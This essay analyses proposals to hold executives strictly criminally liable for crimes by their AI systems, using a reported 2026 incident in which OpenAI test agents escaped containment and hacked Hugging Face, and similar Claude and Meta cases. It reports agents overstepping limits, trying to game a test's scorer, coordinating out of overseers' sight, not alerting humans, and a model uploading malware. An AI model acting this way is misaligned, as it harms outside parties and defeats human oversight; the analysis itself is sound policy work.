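# Strict criminal liability for executives whose AI systems commit crimes

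## What the rule says and who has argued for something like it

Under the proposed rule of strict criminal liability, a chief executive is guilty of a crime when an AI system the company has deployed does something that would be that crime if a person did it, however much care the executive took. No legislature appears to have enacted this rule in full, although several older laws contain parts of it. Interest in the rule grew during 2026, as companies handed more work to AI agents, which run code, send messages or spend money rather than only answer questions. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Over the next three months several writers and a US senator called for criminal charges against AI companies or the people who run them.

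Suppose a furniture retailer puts a sales chatbot on its website, instructed to sell extended warranties and tell the truth. The chatbot assures a customer that the warranty covers water damage, although the warranty text it has on file excludes it. The customer pays $400 for the warranty. Nobody at the company wrote the assurance or knew of it. A human salesman who had read the exclusion and said the same thing to make the sale would be guilty of fraud. Under the chief-executive rule, the retailer's chief executive would be guilty of fraud too, even if she had paid for months of testing and bought the most reliable system on the market.

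### Guilty acts, guilty minds and guilty companies

A crime ordinarily requires a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea. According to *Artificial Guilt?*, a Just Security guide for practising lawyers, the prosecution must prove for most offences that the defendant acted knowingly. That means he was aware of the facts that made his conduct criminal, whether or not he knew the law. Some regulatory offences, such as breaches of export controls, require an intention to do what the law forbids. Deliberate ignorance is no defence, since a prosecutor can prove knowledge by showing that the defendant took care not to find out.

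The furniture case involves a wrongful act, but the programmer, the sales manager and the chief executive all lacked the knowledge that fraud requires, and a court cannot try the chatbot because it is not a person. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, described this problem to the NPR reporter Kaste (2026) as "a hole in the law." Kaste's example was an AI system that controls a bank account and trades on inside information despite being told to stay within the law.

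The chief-executive rule would fill the gap by combining strict liability with vicarious liability, which people often confuse. Strict liability removes the need to prove a state of mind. In most places, for example, a driver is guilty of speeding even if his speedometer was broken. Vicarious liability makes someone answer for what another did. An employer has to pay when a delivery driver hits a cyclist on his rounds, but only if the driver was careless. Under the combined rule, the retailer's chief executive would answer for an act that was not hers, and the prosecutor would not have to prove anything about her state of mind.

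Under the rule, a court would not have to examine the executive's state of mind, but it would still have to consider a mental element. Fraud requires a knowing falsehood, so the court would have to decide whether the chatbot's assurance was the kind of statement that counts as knowing when a person makes it.

Civil liability is a duty to pay the person harmed, and it can be strict without much controversy. A farmer whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops often has to pay for them, however good his fence was, but he isn't convicted of trespass or criminal damage. The state brings a criminal case and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can lead to a criminal record and prison. The furniture customer can probably get his $400 back under existing civil law, and the chief-executive rule would add a criminal conviction for the chief executive.

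Courts also convict companies, which have neither minds nor bodies. The US Supreme Court approved this in 1909, when it upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that its traffic managers had arranged. Corporations already carried on most of the country's business, and the court saw no other effective way to control them. Under this doctrine, when an employee acts on the job for the company's benefit, the employee's actions and knowledge count as the company's. The doctrine therefore requires an employee with a guilty mind, and the chatbot is not an employee. Convicting a company also doesn't make its chief executive a criminal. Forrest suggested to Kaste that courts may eventually separate an AI system's actions from those of its user, as they already do for employees who break company rules when they commit a crime. That would move the law away from the chief-executive rule.

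### Four choices inside the rule

Anyone drafting such a rule has to decide who is liable, for whose acts, what level of fault is required, and what the penalty is. The chief-executive rule takes an extreme position on most of these questions, and a legislature could soften any one of those positions without changing the others.

The rule could apply to the company, the chief executive, or any officer who had the power to prevent the harm. Naming the chief executive makes it clear in advance who is liable, but she would then answer for a subordinate's decision to release a system, while the subordinate goes free. The rule must also specify which company it covers, because many businesses rent their AI from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A rule aimed at the deployer, the business that puts the system to use, would reach the head of a furniture shop that uses the model but possibly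 not the head of the firm that trained it.

As for the act, an AI agent that breaks into a server has acted itself, while a chatbot that explains to a user how to do so has helped with someone else's crime. The law holds a human helper guilty only if the helper wanted the crime to succeed. Just Security illustrates this requirement with two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to get them past moderation and coached the advertisers on wording; two officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx kept shipping for online pharmacies after repeated official warnings that their sales were illegal, but it gave them the same service as any other customer, and the Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial. If a court applied the same test to an AI system, a chatbot that told a user how to buy a gun, with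 no sign of what he planned, would have committed no crime for which the chief executive could be held liable.

Fault is a scale that starts at none and rises through negligence (failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take), recklessness (consciously disregarding a serious risk) and knowledge (being aware of what is happening). Existing law mostly requires fault in the upper part of the scale, which prosecutors find hard to prove against technology companies. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, on the theory that executives knew of the design flaw and left it in to save money, but the jury acquitted. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the distracted backup driver instead. In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller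 of murder after her two large dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored about thirty incidents in which the dogs got out of control or threatened people and other dogs. The state's supreme court later held that the murder charge required her to have known that her conduct endangered life.

What prosecutors could do about the Hugging Face break-in depends on the same scale. Ryan Calo, a co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, thought a criminal case was unlikely to succeed because the company would have to have been at least reckless. He explained this to mean that someone would have to be "substantially certain" of the crime and go ahead regardless, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026). That standard is closer to knowledge than to recklessness as most courts define it.

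The sanction could be a fine, a ban from running a company, or prison. Shareholders bear a company's fine, and a company can often reimburse an executive's fine, but nobody else can serve an executive's prison sentence. A ban falls between a fine and prison, since it ends a career but leaves the person free. Under the full rule, the executive faces whatever penalty the crime carries for an ordinary offender, so she would face very different prison terms for a chatbot's $400 fraud and an agent's attack on a hospital.

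### The calls of 2026

Five published pieces call for something close to this rule. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* appeared in July on LessWrong, a forum whose users have long discussed AI risk. In September, Common Dreams published the opinion article *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026), and then the economist Dean Baker compared the heads of AI companies with drunk drivers in the column *On the Money* (Baker, 2026). In October, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont addressed the same theme in a short online note (Sanders, 2026). A week later, Fortune published an investor's essay, *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026), which argued that company leaders should face personal consequences.

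| | Who answers | For whose act | Fault required | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief-executive rule | Chief executive | The AI system's | None | That of the crime, prison included |
| Sanders | Chief executives | The product's | None named | Prosecution |
| Common Dreams | Executives of the top AI companies | The autonomous system's | None named | Prosecution |
| LessWrong post | Whoever runs the model, usually a company | The AI system's | None in any human | Mostly fines |
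| Baker | Companies and their chief executives | The AI system's, after a careless release | Going ahead without necessary safeguards | Fines and prison |
| Tsetis | The individuals behind a decision | Their own | Mostly knowledge | Civil or criminal, left open |

Sanders comes closest to proposing this rule, in a note of fewer than fifty words. He listed a fake homicide tip, twenty fraudulent visa applications and hacked websites, said that anyone else would face arrest for them, and concluded: "Prosecute CEOs when their products break the law". He names no fault requirement, but he argues for equal treatment, and an ordinary person who phones in a fake homicide tip knows that it is fake. Taken literally, the "same standard" would therefore require mens rea. His bill of the same autumn would instead make it a crime to build superintelligent AI, with up to 20 years in prison, according to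 TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026). Building something is a human decision, which a court can judge in the usual way.

The Common Dreams article opens with the question of whether executives would adopt stronger safety measures if they faced prosecution "whenever" a system they had created committed a cyberattack or another unlawful act. The word "whenever" appears to leave no room for a defence of reasonable care. Unlike the chief-executive rule, this liability would cover executives in general, and it would fall on those at the company that developed the system rather than the one that deployed it. Facing prosecution also does not make guilt certain, since under present law a prosecutor still has to prove what the executive knew.

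The LessWrong post goes as far as the chief-executive rule on fault, but stops well short of it on who is held liable. Its author wants the law to treat whoever deploys a model, meaning whoever runs it, as having done what the model did. Anthropic would be liable for its model Claude even when running it on hardware rented from Google. Google would be liable if it ran Kimi, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and so would a private person running a model on a home computer. In the furniture case, then, the retailer could leave the risk with Anthropic by paying for Claude, but would take it on by running Kimi itself. If a crime requires intent, the court would look for it in the AI. The author suggests reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), examining its internal activations, or simply judging by outcomes.

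The author would apply the doctrine that convicts companies for their employees' crimes, treating the AI as the employee. When other forum members questioned this, the author said that chief executives rarely go to prison even when courts convict their companies, and that the aim was to make firms spend enough on safeguards to keep their fines far below their profits. One commenter asked why the liability should then be criminal at all. Another doubted the comparison with employees. This commenter argued that if a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors would very probably have left the company alone, because state laws and Justice Department guidelines discourage charging a firm over one misdeed by junior staff. The author replied that prosecutors would bring charges over a regular pattern. This concedes much of the objection, because the rule would then either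 leave an AI's first offence unpunished or treat the company more harshly than it would be treated for an employee's first offence.

Baker wants executives to face a real prospect of prison. He names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, and says they could lose their money and spend years behind bars. In his hypothetical examples, an AI system breaks into a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes, falsifies clinical-trial data so that regulators approve a dangerous drug, or wrecks a bank's records beyond repair. He proposes no new statute because he thinks existing laws suffice. He looks to state prosecutors because he does not trust the federal Justice Department to act in the public interest.

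Baker's drunk-driving comparison departs from the full rule. A drunk driver commits an offence whether or not he hits anyone, while a sober, careful driver who hits a pedestrian has usually committed none. Applied to AI, the offence is releasing a dangerous system without adequate safeguards, and Baker does write of executives who push ahead "without necessary safeguards". One sentence in his column is broader and refers to accountability for any harm caused. But he also relies on existing law, which supports a narrower rule because Calo and Just Security find that it requires recklessness or worse. Another version of the column, Resilience's *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them* (2026), also proposes milder sanctions for executives, namely serious monetary risk and "possibly" prosecution and jail.

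Tsetis proposes the narrowest liability. He co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and now invests in Anthropic and xAI. At Nutrafol, he writes, he was legally responsible if the product hurt someone, and that worry led him to look for dangers no checklist mentioned and to make sure he heard bad news early. He rejects punishment for every failure because no one can guarantee that an AI system is safe. He has in mind leaders who release a system despite knowing of serious risks, who underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. Underfunding a safety team might be only negligence, but the other cases involve leaders who knew of a problem. His proposal would not punish the chief executive of the furniture company.

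Most of these writers want less than the chief-executive rule, and the two calls closest to it are a slogan and a question. More developed proposals take other approaches. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, described in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would convict a company for its own failure to prevent harm.

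### Arguments on each side

Supporters argue from incentives, fairness and the state of the law. The LessWrong post argues that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent a harm carries full responsibility for it, because that party then spends money on reducing the harm rather than on paperwork to prove itself blameless. A commenter there added that a negligence rule discourages companies from studying the dangers of their own models, since the findings could be used as evidence against them. Tsetis argues that a fine on the company is just another expense, while the executives who stand to make billions from a risky decision have nothing of their own at stake. Baker sees criminal law as a check that does not depend on the competence of federal regulators. Strict liability would also close the gap Forrest described, in which someone is the victim of a real crime but nobody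 is legally guilty of it.

Opponents object first that criminal punishment is for people who have done wrong, and the rule would imprison some who have not. One commenter on the LessWrong post compared it to treating the owner of a dog that bites as if he had bitten the victim himself. Others there argued that nobody can yet build a model that never breaks the law, so the rule would amount to a ban on advanced AI, or would at least create a culture of self-protection that would deprive the public of much of the technology's benefit. Some thought it hopeless to look for intent in a machine, because an AI system has no mental states and a jury would acquit every time. Several thought damages and ordinary negligence law could fill any gap. There was also a worry that developers would evade the rule, since a developer that is liable for every model it runs has a strong reason to give the weights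 to others and let them run the model.

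## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The July intrusion that prompted several of these calls is unusually well documented. OpenAI and Hugging Face each published an account, and outside researchers obtained more than a thousand records of what the agents did and wrote. These sources make it possible to apply each element of the chief-executive rule to a real event.

### What happened in July

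According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. Each task asks a model to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of text. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them without all the safeguards it applies to its products. Most of the activity came from a research model the company never intended to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, in sealed environments with no internet access.

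Some of the tasks had no solution, and OpenAI's models had never got 198 of them right. Agents stuck on such tasks found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet, where they looked for help with cheating. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of the research model, and the other 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

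The agents were mainly looking for clues to how the test was scored. On July 10 one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online. Over the following weekend the agents used these and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They took full control of one server, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected credentials for the company's messaging system. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also put some private test data into a public dataset. None of this helped the agents' scores. Soon after the message board appeared, they had worked out how to generate the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that a scorer would check their methods and fail them, although OpenAI had set up no such check.

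Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing whose AI was responsible. It had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's alarms went off on July 19, when the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and were taking control of a research cluster there. Staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, and OpenAI announced the link on July 21. In an update a week later, OpenAI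 (2026) added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

There had been earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On July 4 the agents' traffic knocked out an internal server. Security staff closed the holes they knew of and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

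### Disclosures from other companies

The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported six runs in which Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing contractor had left the connection open, so the models got out without breaking through any barrier. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

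The three Claude models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but carried on. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that uploading malicious software to a public software library would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation and uploaded it. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the software. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

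Reports of more cases followed. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's August 5 disclosure and traced the incident to a configuration error. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) named the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned how Meta authorised weaker guardrails during tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model had internet access by design in that test. In September, the software developer Willison (2026) described two more cases on his blog. Google had known since July about intrusions by its own model but said nothing until the Wall Street Journal asked, and independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents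 had attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May.

### Why nobody was an obvious defendant

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation, but only if the defendant does so knowingly or intentionally. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department guidance that a prosecutor must be ready to prove the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised.

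Nobody at OpenAI clearly fits that description. The researchers who launched the test intended the agents to hack practice software that OpenAI was entitled to attack. The team that saw strange behaviour in May could not have known about a break-in at Hugging Face that happened in July. The chief executive was further from events than either. OpenAI says that no human directed the attack. The agents did not tell anyone about it. METR searched its transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. The company could be guilty only through an employee with a guilty mind, and the agents could not be defendants because they are not legal persons.

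Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not rely on the current Act. He also doubted that amending it would help, because he thought such laws should work the same way whatever the technology. The chief-executive rule would depart from that principle by convicting a chief executive when the company's AI system hacks someone but not when an employee does.

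Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, disagreed with Bailey. He argued that only the first company to suffer such an incident can say it did not know its models could do this, and that after a second, third or fourth incident, the company behind the next one acts knowingly. His argument has some force, and the record against OpenAI may grow. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the state sued the company in November, alleging that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the July attack. But a company can know that its agents might break into some computer without knowing that they are breaking into a particular one. Its fault is closer to recklessness, and the Act does not punish reckless access. Kajunju's argument also concerns what the company knew. To convict the chief executive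 under present law, a prosecutor would have to show that she knew too.

Officials mostly used other tools. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Fifteen state attorneys general told the company to keep its records, according to Stan's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Senator Hawley opened an inquiry and called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

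Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident would make it read like an indictment "containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". *AI models are escaping their cages*, a piece from Representative Lieu's office, likewise says that a human who did what the agents did would have committed a felony.

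The substitution works because it introduces a person who could have known the hack was unauthorised. If an employee had written, as one agent did, that the user had authorised only the practice target and not Hugging Face, a prosecutor would have strong evidence of that knowledge. But Ohm's rewritten report incriminates the employee, not the chief executive, who would be no more guilty of an employee's secret hack than of an employee's burglary. Even the company might have a defence, since an employee who cheated on OpenAI's own test would hardly be acting for its benefit. Ohm's test shows that there is a crime with no criminal, but holding the chief executive criminally liable for it requires a separate argument.

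### Was the system deployed?

The rule applies to AI systems that a company has deployed, and OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI's account contrasts the test runs with its "externally deployed" models. If "deployed" is used in that sense, the rule would not cover most of the incident that made people want it. It might still cover the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, although they were running without their usual filters against hacking.

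A legislature could avoid this result by counting internal use as deployment. Hugging Face would have had to rebuild the same servers whether or not the model that broke in had been released. But companies remove safeguards in testing to learn how dangerous a model is before they release it. If a chief executive were liable for whatever happened in a test, she could lower her risk by ordering fewer tests or keeping the safeguards on, and the company would know less about the model when it went on sale.

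A compromise would treat a system as deployed once its actions reach a computer outside the company. This would cover the Hugging Face attack but not a test that stays on the company's own computers. The chief executive would still go to prison if a test got out in a way that her best engineers had failed to foresee, but she would have a reason to spend money on containment and no reason to cut back on tests that stay contained.

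The drafters would also have to define who the deployer is when several organisations share a test. Anthropic wrote the instructions for its runs, while its contractor, Irregular, supplied the environment that turned out to be open. In the British case, the AI Security Institute ran a model that Anthropic had built. If the deployer is whoever runs the model, the head of the institute, a government body that tests whether such models are dangerous, would be liable.

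### Which crime was it, and how many?

Under the rule, the chief executive is liable for the AI system's crime, so applying it requires identifying that crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act contains several possibilities. Obtaining information by unauthorised access is ordinarily a misdemeanour with up to a year in prison, but it becomes a felony with up to five years if, for example, the information is worth more than $5,000. Deliberately causing serious damage can bring up to ten years. OpenAI's summary and Hugging Face's first notice give no dollar figure for the losses.

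Each of these offences also has its own mental element. The agents' writings are good evidence that they intended to get in and take information, but much weaker evidence that they intended to cause damage. METR describes one agent that obtained a key it could have used to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. The agent wrote that doing so would be an ethical risk outside its task, and it did not do it, though it went on using stolen credentials. A court that took the agents' reasoning seriously would probably settle on the lesser offence.

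Some 700 agents entered dozens of servers. The chief executive would have committed hundreds of crimes in a weekend if each agent is a separate offender, but might have committed only a few if all the copies of a model count as one. The legislature would have to choose how to count them, because laws written for people are based on the assumption that one offender has one body and one mind.

The agents also broke into OpenAI's own research network. An outsider who did that would be guilty of hacking OpenAI, so if the rule were read literally, OpenAI's chief executive would be guilty of a crime against his own company. A sensible version would cover only harm to outsiders.

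### Can an AI intend a crime?

A court applying the rule could avoid most of the philosophical dispute about whether a machine can intend anything, because the rule depends only on whether the conduct would be a crime if a person did it. An American jury usually decides what a defendant knew or meant, largely by inferring it from what he did and said. It could draw the same inferences about a hypothetical person who had acted and written as the agents did. But a judge or a legislature would first have to settle what the jury should look for.

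It is most natural to infer intent from goal-directed behaviour. The agents pursued one aim for days, changed their methods when something failed, and divided the work among themselves. One submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. Some agents withdrew because they judged the attack wrong. Another agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of the task but concluded: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent that had hesitated went ahead when a second agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation, though a human burglar could not use another burglar's permission as a defence.

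A defence lawyer would press hard on two weaknesses in this evidence. METR's finding that agents recognised the attack as out of bounds is based on checks of only 10 to 30 transcripts. METR also relied on AI models to read most of the material, and they made errors that took the investigators some time to catch. A larger problem is that companies can influence what their models believe and write. Mythos 5 seems to have thought it was in a simulation, and a person who honestly believed that would not be knowingly breaking into anything, unless they had deliberately avoided learning the truth. So a company could protect its chief executive by telling every model that its surroundings are simulated, or by training models to leave their doubts out of their written reasoning. The second would be especially harmful because OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning to detect misbehaviour.

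An objective standard would remove this opportunity. The court would ask what a reasonable person in the system's position would have known, whatever the system concluded. This changes the outcome for Mythos 5, which needed an email account to upload its software and looked for a phone number to get one, then for money to pay for the number. Anthropic concedes that a human participant would probably have realized from all this that the exercise had become real. But the standard is also harsher than the one the Act applies to people. A human hacker who made an honest and foolish mistake could be acquitted, while the chief executive would be convicted because her company's AI system had made the same mistake.

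The legislature could instead drop the intent element and convict whenever an AI system enters a computer without permission. Nobody would have to interpret transcripts, but the rule would punish acts that are not crimes when people do them. One of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's software belonged to a security company that routinely downloads new software to scan it for viruses. Claude had no information about this company when it uploaded the file. An ordinary office agent would also make its chief executive a criminal if it followed a link to a page someone had forgotten to lock.

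The choice matters a great deal to the verdict, as the likely results for four sets of agents show.

| | What the system concluded | Intent read from behaviour | Objective standard | Intent dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face was outside the task | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but, in at least two of four runs, part of the exercise | Arguable | Guilty | Guilty |
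| Claude Mythos 5 | It was still in a simulation | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| Anthropic's research model | The target was simulated, until it decided otherwise and stopped | Not guilty | Arguable | Guilty |

Only the first approach is consistent with holding an AI system to the law that binds people. It is also the easiest for companies to manipulate, and it would make an executive's freedom depend on differences between models that she may have had no part in designing.

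### The dog and the employee

The LessWrong commenter who objected with the example of a biting dog still thought the owner should pay for the stitches, and perhaps more if the dog had bitten before. Similarly, in many American states an owner who knows a dog is dangerous must pay for a bite however careful he was, which is close to Kajunju's argument about second and third incidents. Serious criminal charges, however, depend on the owner's state of mind, as they did for Marjorie Knoller when her dogs killed a neighbour.

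The comparison with a dog is imperfect, because a dog cannot explain in writing that what it is about to do is off limits. Companies also shape their models far more than most owners shape their dogs. OpenAI found that during one training run its agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour without the company noticing. This strengthens the case against the company, but the fault lies in what people did during training.

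OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It now believes that the current version of those monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, giving the models the settings and instructions used in ChatGPT cut their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These findings support the case for tough liability, since they suggest that OpenAI could have prevented the harm with tools it largely had. But a court applying a negligence rule would use the same findings to decide who was guilty. Under the chief-executive rule they would not affect the verdict, and an executive who had switched on every monitor would be just as guilty if the agents got through.

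The other objection uses Ohm's substitution to argue against the proposal, since prosecutors would rarely charge a company over one employee's hack. Its weak point is the assumption that the agents count as one employee. Prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company consider how widespread the wrongdoing was. If 700 employees had spent a weekend breaking into another firm and had hardly considered telling a manager, no prosecutor would treat it as one junior employee's misdeed. Whether 700 copies of a model are more like 700 employees or one very busy employee is the same counting problem as before, and it has no obvious answer.

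A better reply from supporters of liability is that punishment and dismissal would stop an employee who hacked Hugging Face from doing it again. He could go to prison, and he would almost certainly lose his job and with it his access to OpenAI's computers. But no court can punish a model, and nothing in criminal law forces a company to stop using one.

In July, OpenAI took only part of the system out of service. It deactivated and encrypted the research model and cut off its researchers' access, which is about as close as a company can come to dismissing a model. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available to the public when METR published its report in late August. METR had used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, including those of copies of the same model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators warned that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

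The reply is therefore right about the gap, but imprisoning the chief executive would not directly fill it, because her conviction would leave the model running under her successor. A court could order the model withdrawn or retrained without convicting anybody, and that would serve the same purpose as a dismissal.

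## How the threat of prison would enter a decision to release a model

A conviction comes after an AI system has done its damage, so the chief-executive rule could reduce harm mainly by changing what executives decide beforehand, while prison is still only a threat. Economists have a simple account of how such threats work. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to get more out of it than he would from using his time and money in some other way. On this view, criminals have much the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker wrote the value of an offence to the offender as

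EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is what the offence brings in, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U converts money into satisfaction. For someone indifferent to risk, this comes down to Y minus p × f. The threat deters him when the expected penalty, p × f, exceeds the gain.

The chief-executive rule adds a step to this reasoning because the chief executive chooses only how likely her AI system is to commit a crime, whereas Becker's offender chooses whether to commit one.

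### An invented release decision

Suppose a chief executive is about to release an AI agent and can add a safeguard, such as requiring a person to approve any action on an outside computer. The figures that follow are invented. Skipping the safeguard is worth $1 million a year to her, because the agent sells better without it and her bonus depends on profits. The chance that the agent commits a serious crime during the year is 10% without the safeguard and 4% with it. A conviction would bring prison time, lost earnings and disgrace, which together would be as bad for her as losing $50 million. Let q be the probability that a crime by the agent leads to her conviction.

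The safeguard reduces the risk by six percentage points, so it lowers her expected penalty by 0.06 × q × $50 million. If she thinks only of her own position, she will choose it when this saving exceeds the $1 million she gives up, which requires q to be more than a third.

If q is 5%, her expected penalty is $250,000 a year without the safeguard and $100,000 with it. She would give up $1 million to save $150,000, so she skips it. If q is 50%, the expected penalties are $2.5 million and $1 million, and saving $1.5 million is enough to persuade her to use it. But even after taking the precaution the rule is supposed to encourage, she still faces an expected penalty of $1 million a year and a 2% annual chance of conviction, or about 18% over ten years in the job.

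The rule would raise q by making convictions easier to win, since the prosecutor would not have to prove what the executive knew. It would not make anyone more likely to notice the crime or trace it to a company, which has to happen before a trial. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first whose AI had broken in. If the authorities can trace only one AI crime in five, q cannot exceed 20% even if every trial ends in a conviction, and the executive in the example will skip the safeguard.

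A legislature might try to make up for a low q with harsher sentences. At 5%, a conviction would have to cost the executive more than $333 million, and it is hard to impose that much with a sentence that fits the crime. People may also respond less to severity than the arithmetic implies. Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of conviction matters more than the punishment, although he knew of no theory that explained it. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, cite later evidence that supports this view. Arlen and Kornhauser (2023), in *Battle for Our Souls*, rebuilt the theory with findings from psychology, including the law's power to deter by expressing condemnation. In their summary for ProMarket, they conclude that even this kind of deterrence requires governments to catch and punish most offenders reliably.

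The decision also depends on how much the executive would gain by skipping the safeguard. Even if every crime led to a conviction, the safeguard would save her only $3 million a year, so she would skip it if doing so earned her $4 million. Executives who stand to make billions, like those Tsetis has in mind, may value their freedom at far more than $50 million, but a threat that would terrify the head of a furniture shop could still be small compared with what they hope to gain.

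### Taking care and deciding whether to release

Civil liability can be strict or depend on negligence. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how people, such as drivers, behave under the two rules. Under a negligence rule, a driver who takes due care never has to pay for an accident, so he takes due care. Under strict liability, he pays for every accident he causes, so he also takes care, adopting any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

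But careful drivers still hit pedestrians, and the more they drive, the more pedestrians they hit. Under the negligence rule, a driver ignores this when deciding whether to go out, so he may take trips that matter little to him. Under strict liability, he drives only if the trip is worth more to him than the damages he can expect to pay. A strictly liable taxi driver likewise raises his fares to cover accidents, so people take fewer rides.

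The same reasoning applies to the invented agent. Suppose a serious crime does $100 million of harm and the safeguard costs the company $3 million a year. The safeguard prevents $6 million of expected harm a year, so a company that could pay the damages would buy it under either negligence or strict liability. The remaining 4% risk is another $4 million of expected harm a year. If the agent brings in $5 million a year before these costs, a company under the negligence rule would release it with the safeguard and make $2 million. A strictly liable company would also expect to pay $4 million in damages, so it would lose $2 million by releasing the agent and would keep it off the market. Keeping it off the market is the right decision if the $5 million is the agent's full value to everyone.

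Shavell's argument is strongest when the victims are strangers to the business. Customers who knew how often a shop's chatbot lied could shop elsewhere, so the shop would have a reason to fix or withdraw the chatbot even without strict liability. Hugging Face, by contrast, could not opt out of OpenAI's test.

Strict liability works in this way because the damages equal the harm, but prison terms have no such link to it. After fitting the safeguard, the executive faces an expected penalty of $1 million when q is 50%, while the public faces expected harm of $4 million. The expected penalty can also exceed the expected harm. Suppose the furniture retailer's chatbot has a 4% chance of committing a single $400 fraud, and a fraud conviction would be as bad for the retailer's chief executive as losing $5 million. At the same q, she would face an expected penalty of $100,000 for expected harm of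 $16, so she would have good reason to switch off the chatbot even though it serves nearly everyone well.

Fitting the sentence to the harm would be difficult even if the legislature tried. According to a survey of enforcement theory on FindLaw, no simple formula gives the best prison term, because imprisonment uses up society's resources. It takes guards, buildings and years of the prisoner's life, whereas a fine moves money from one person to another.

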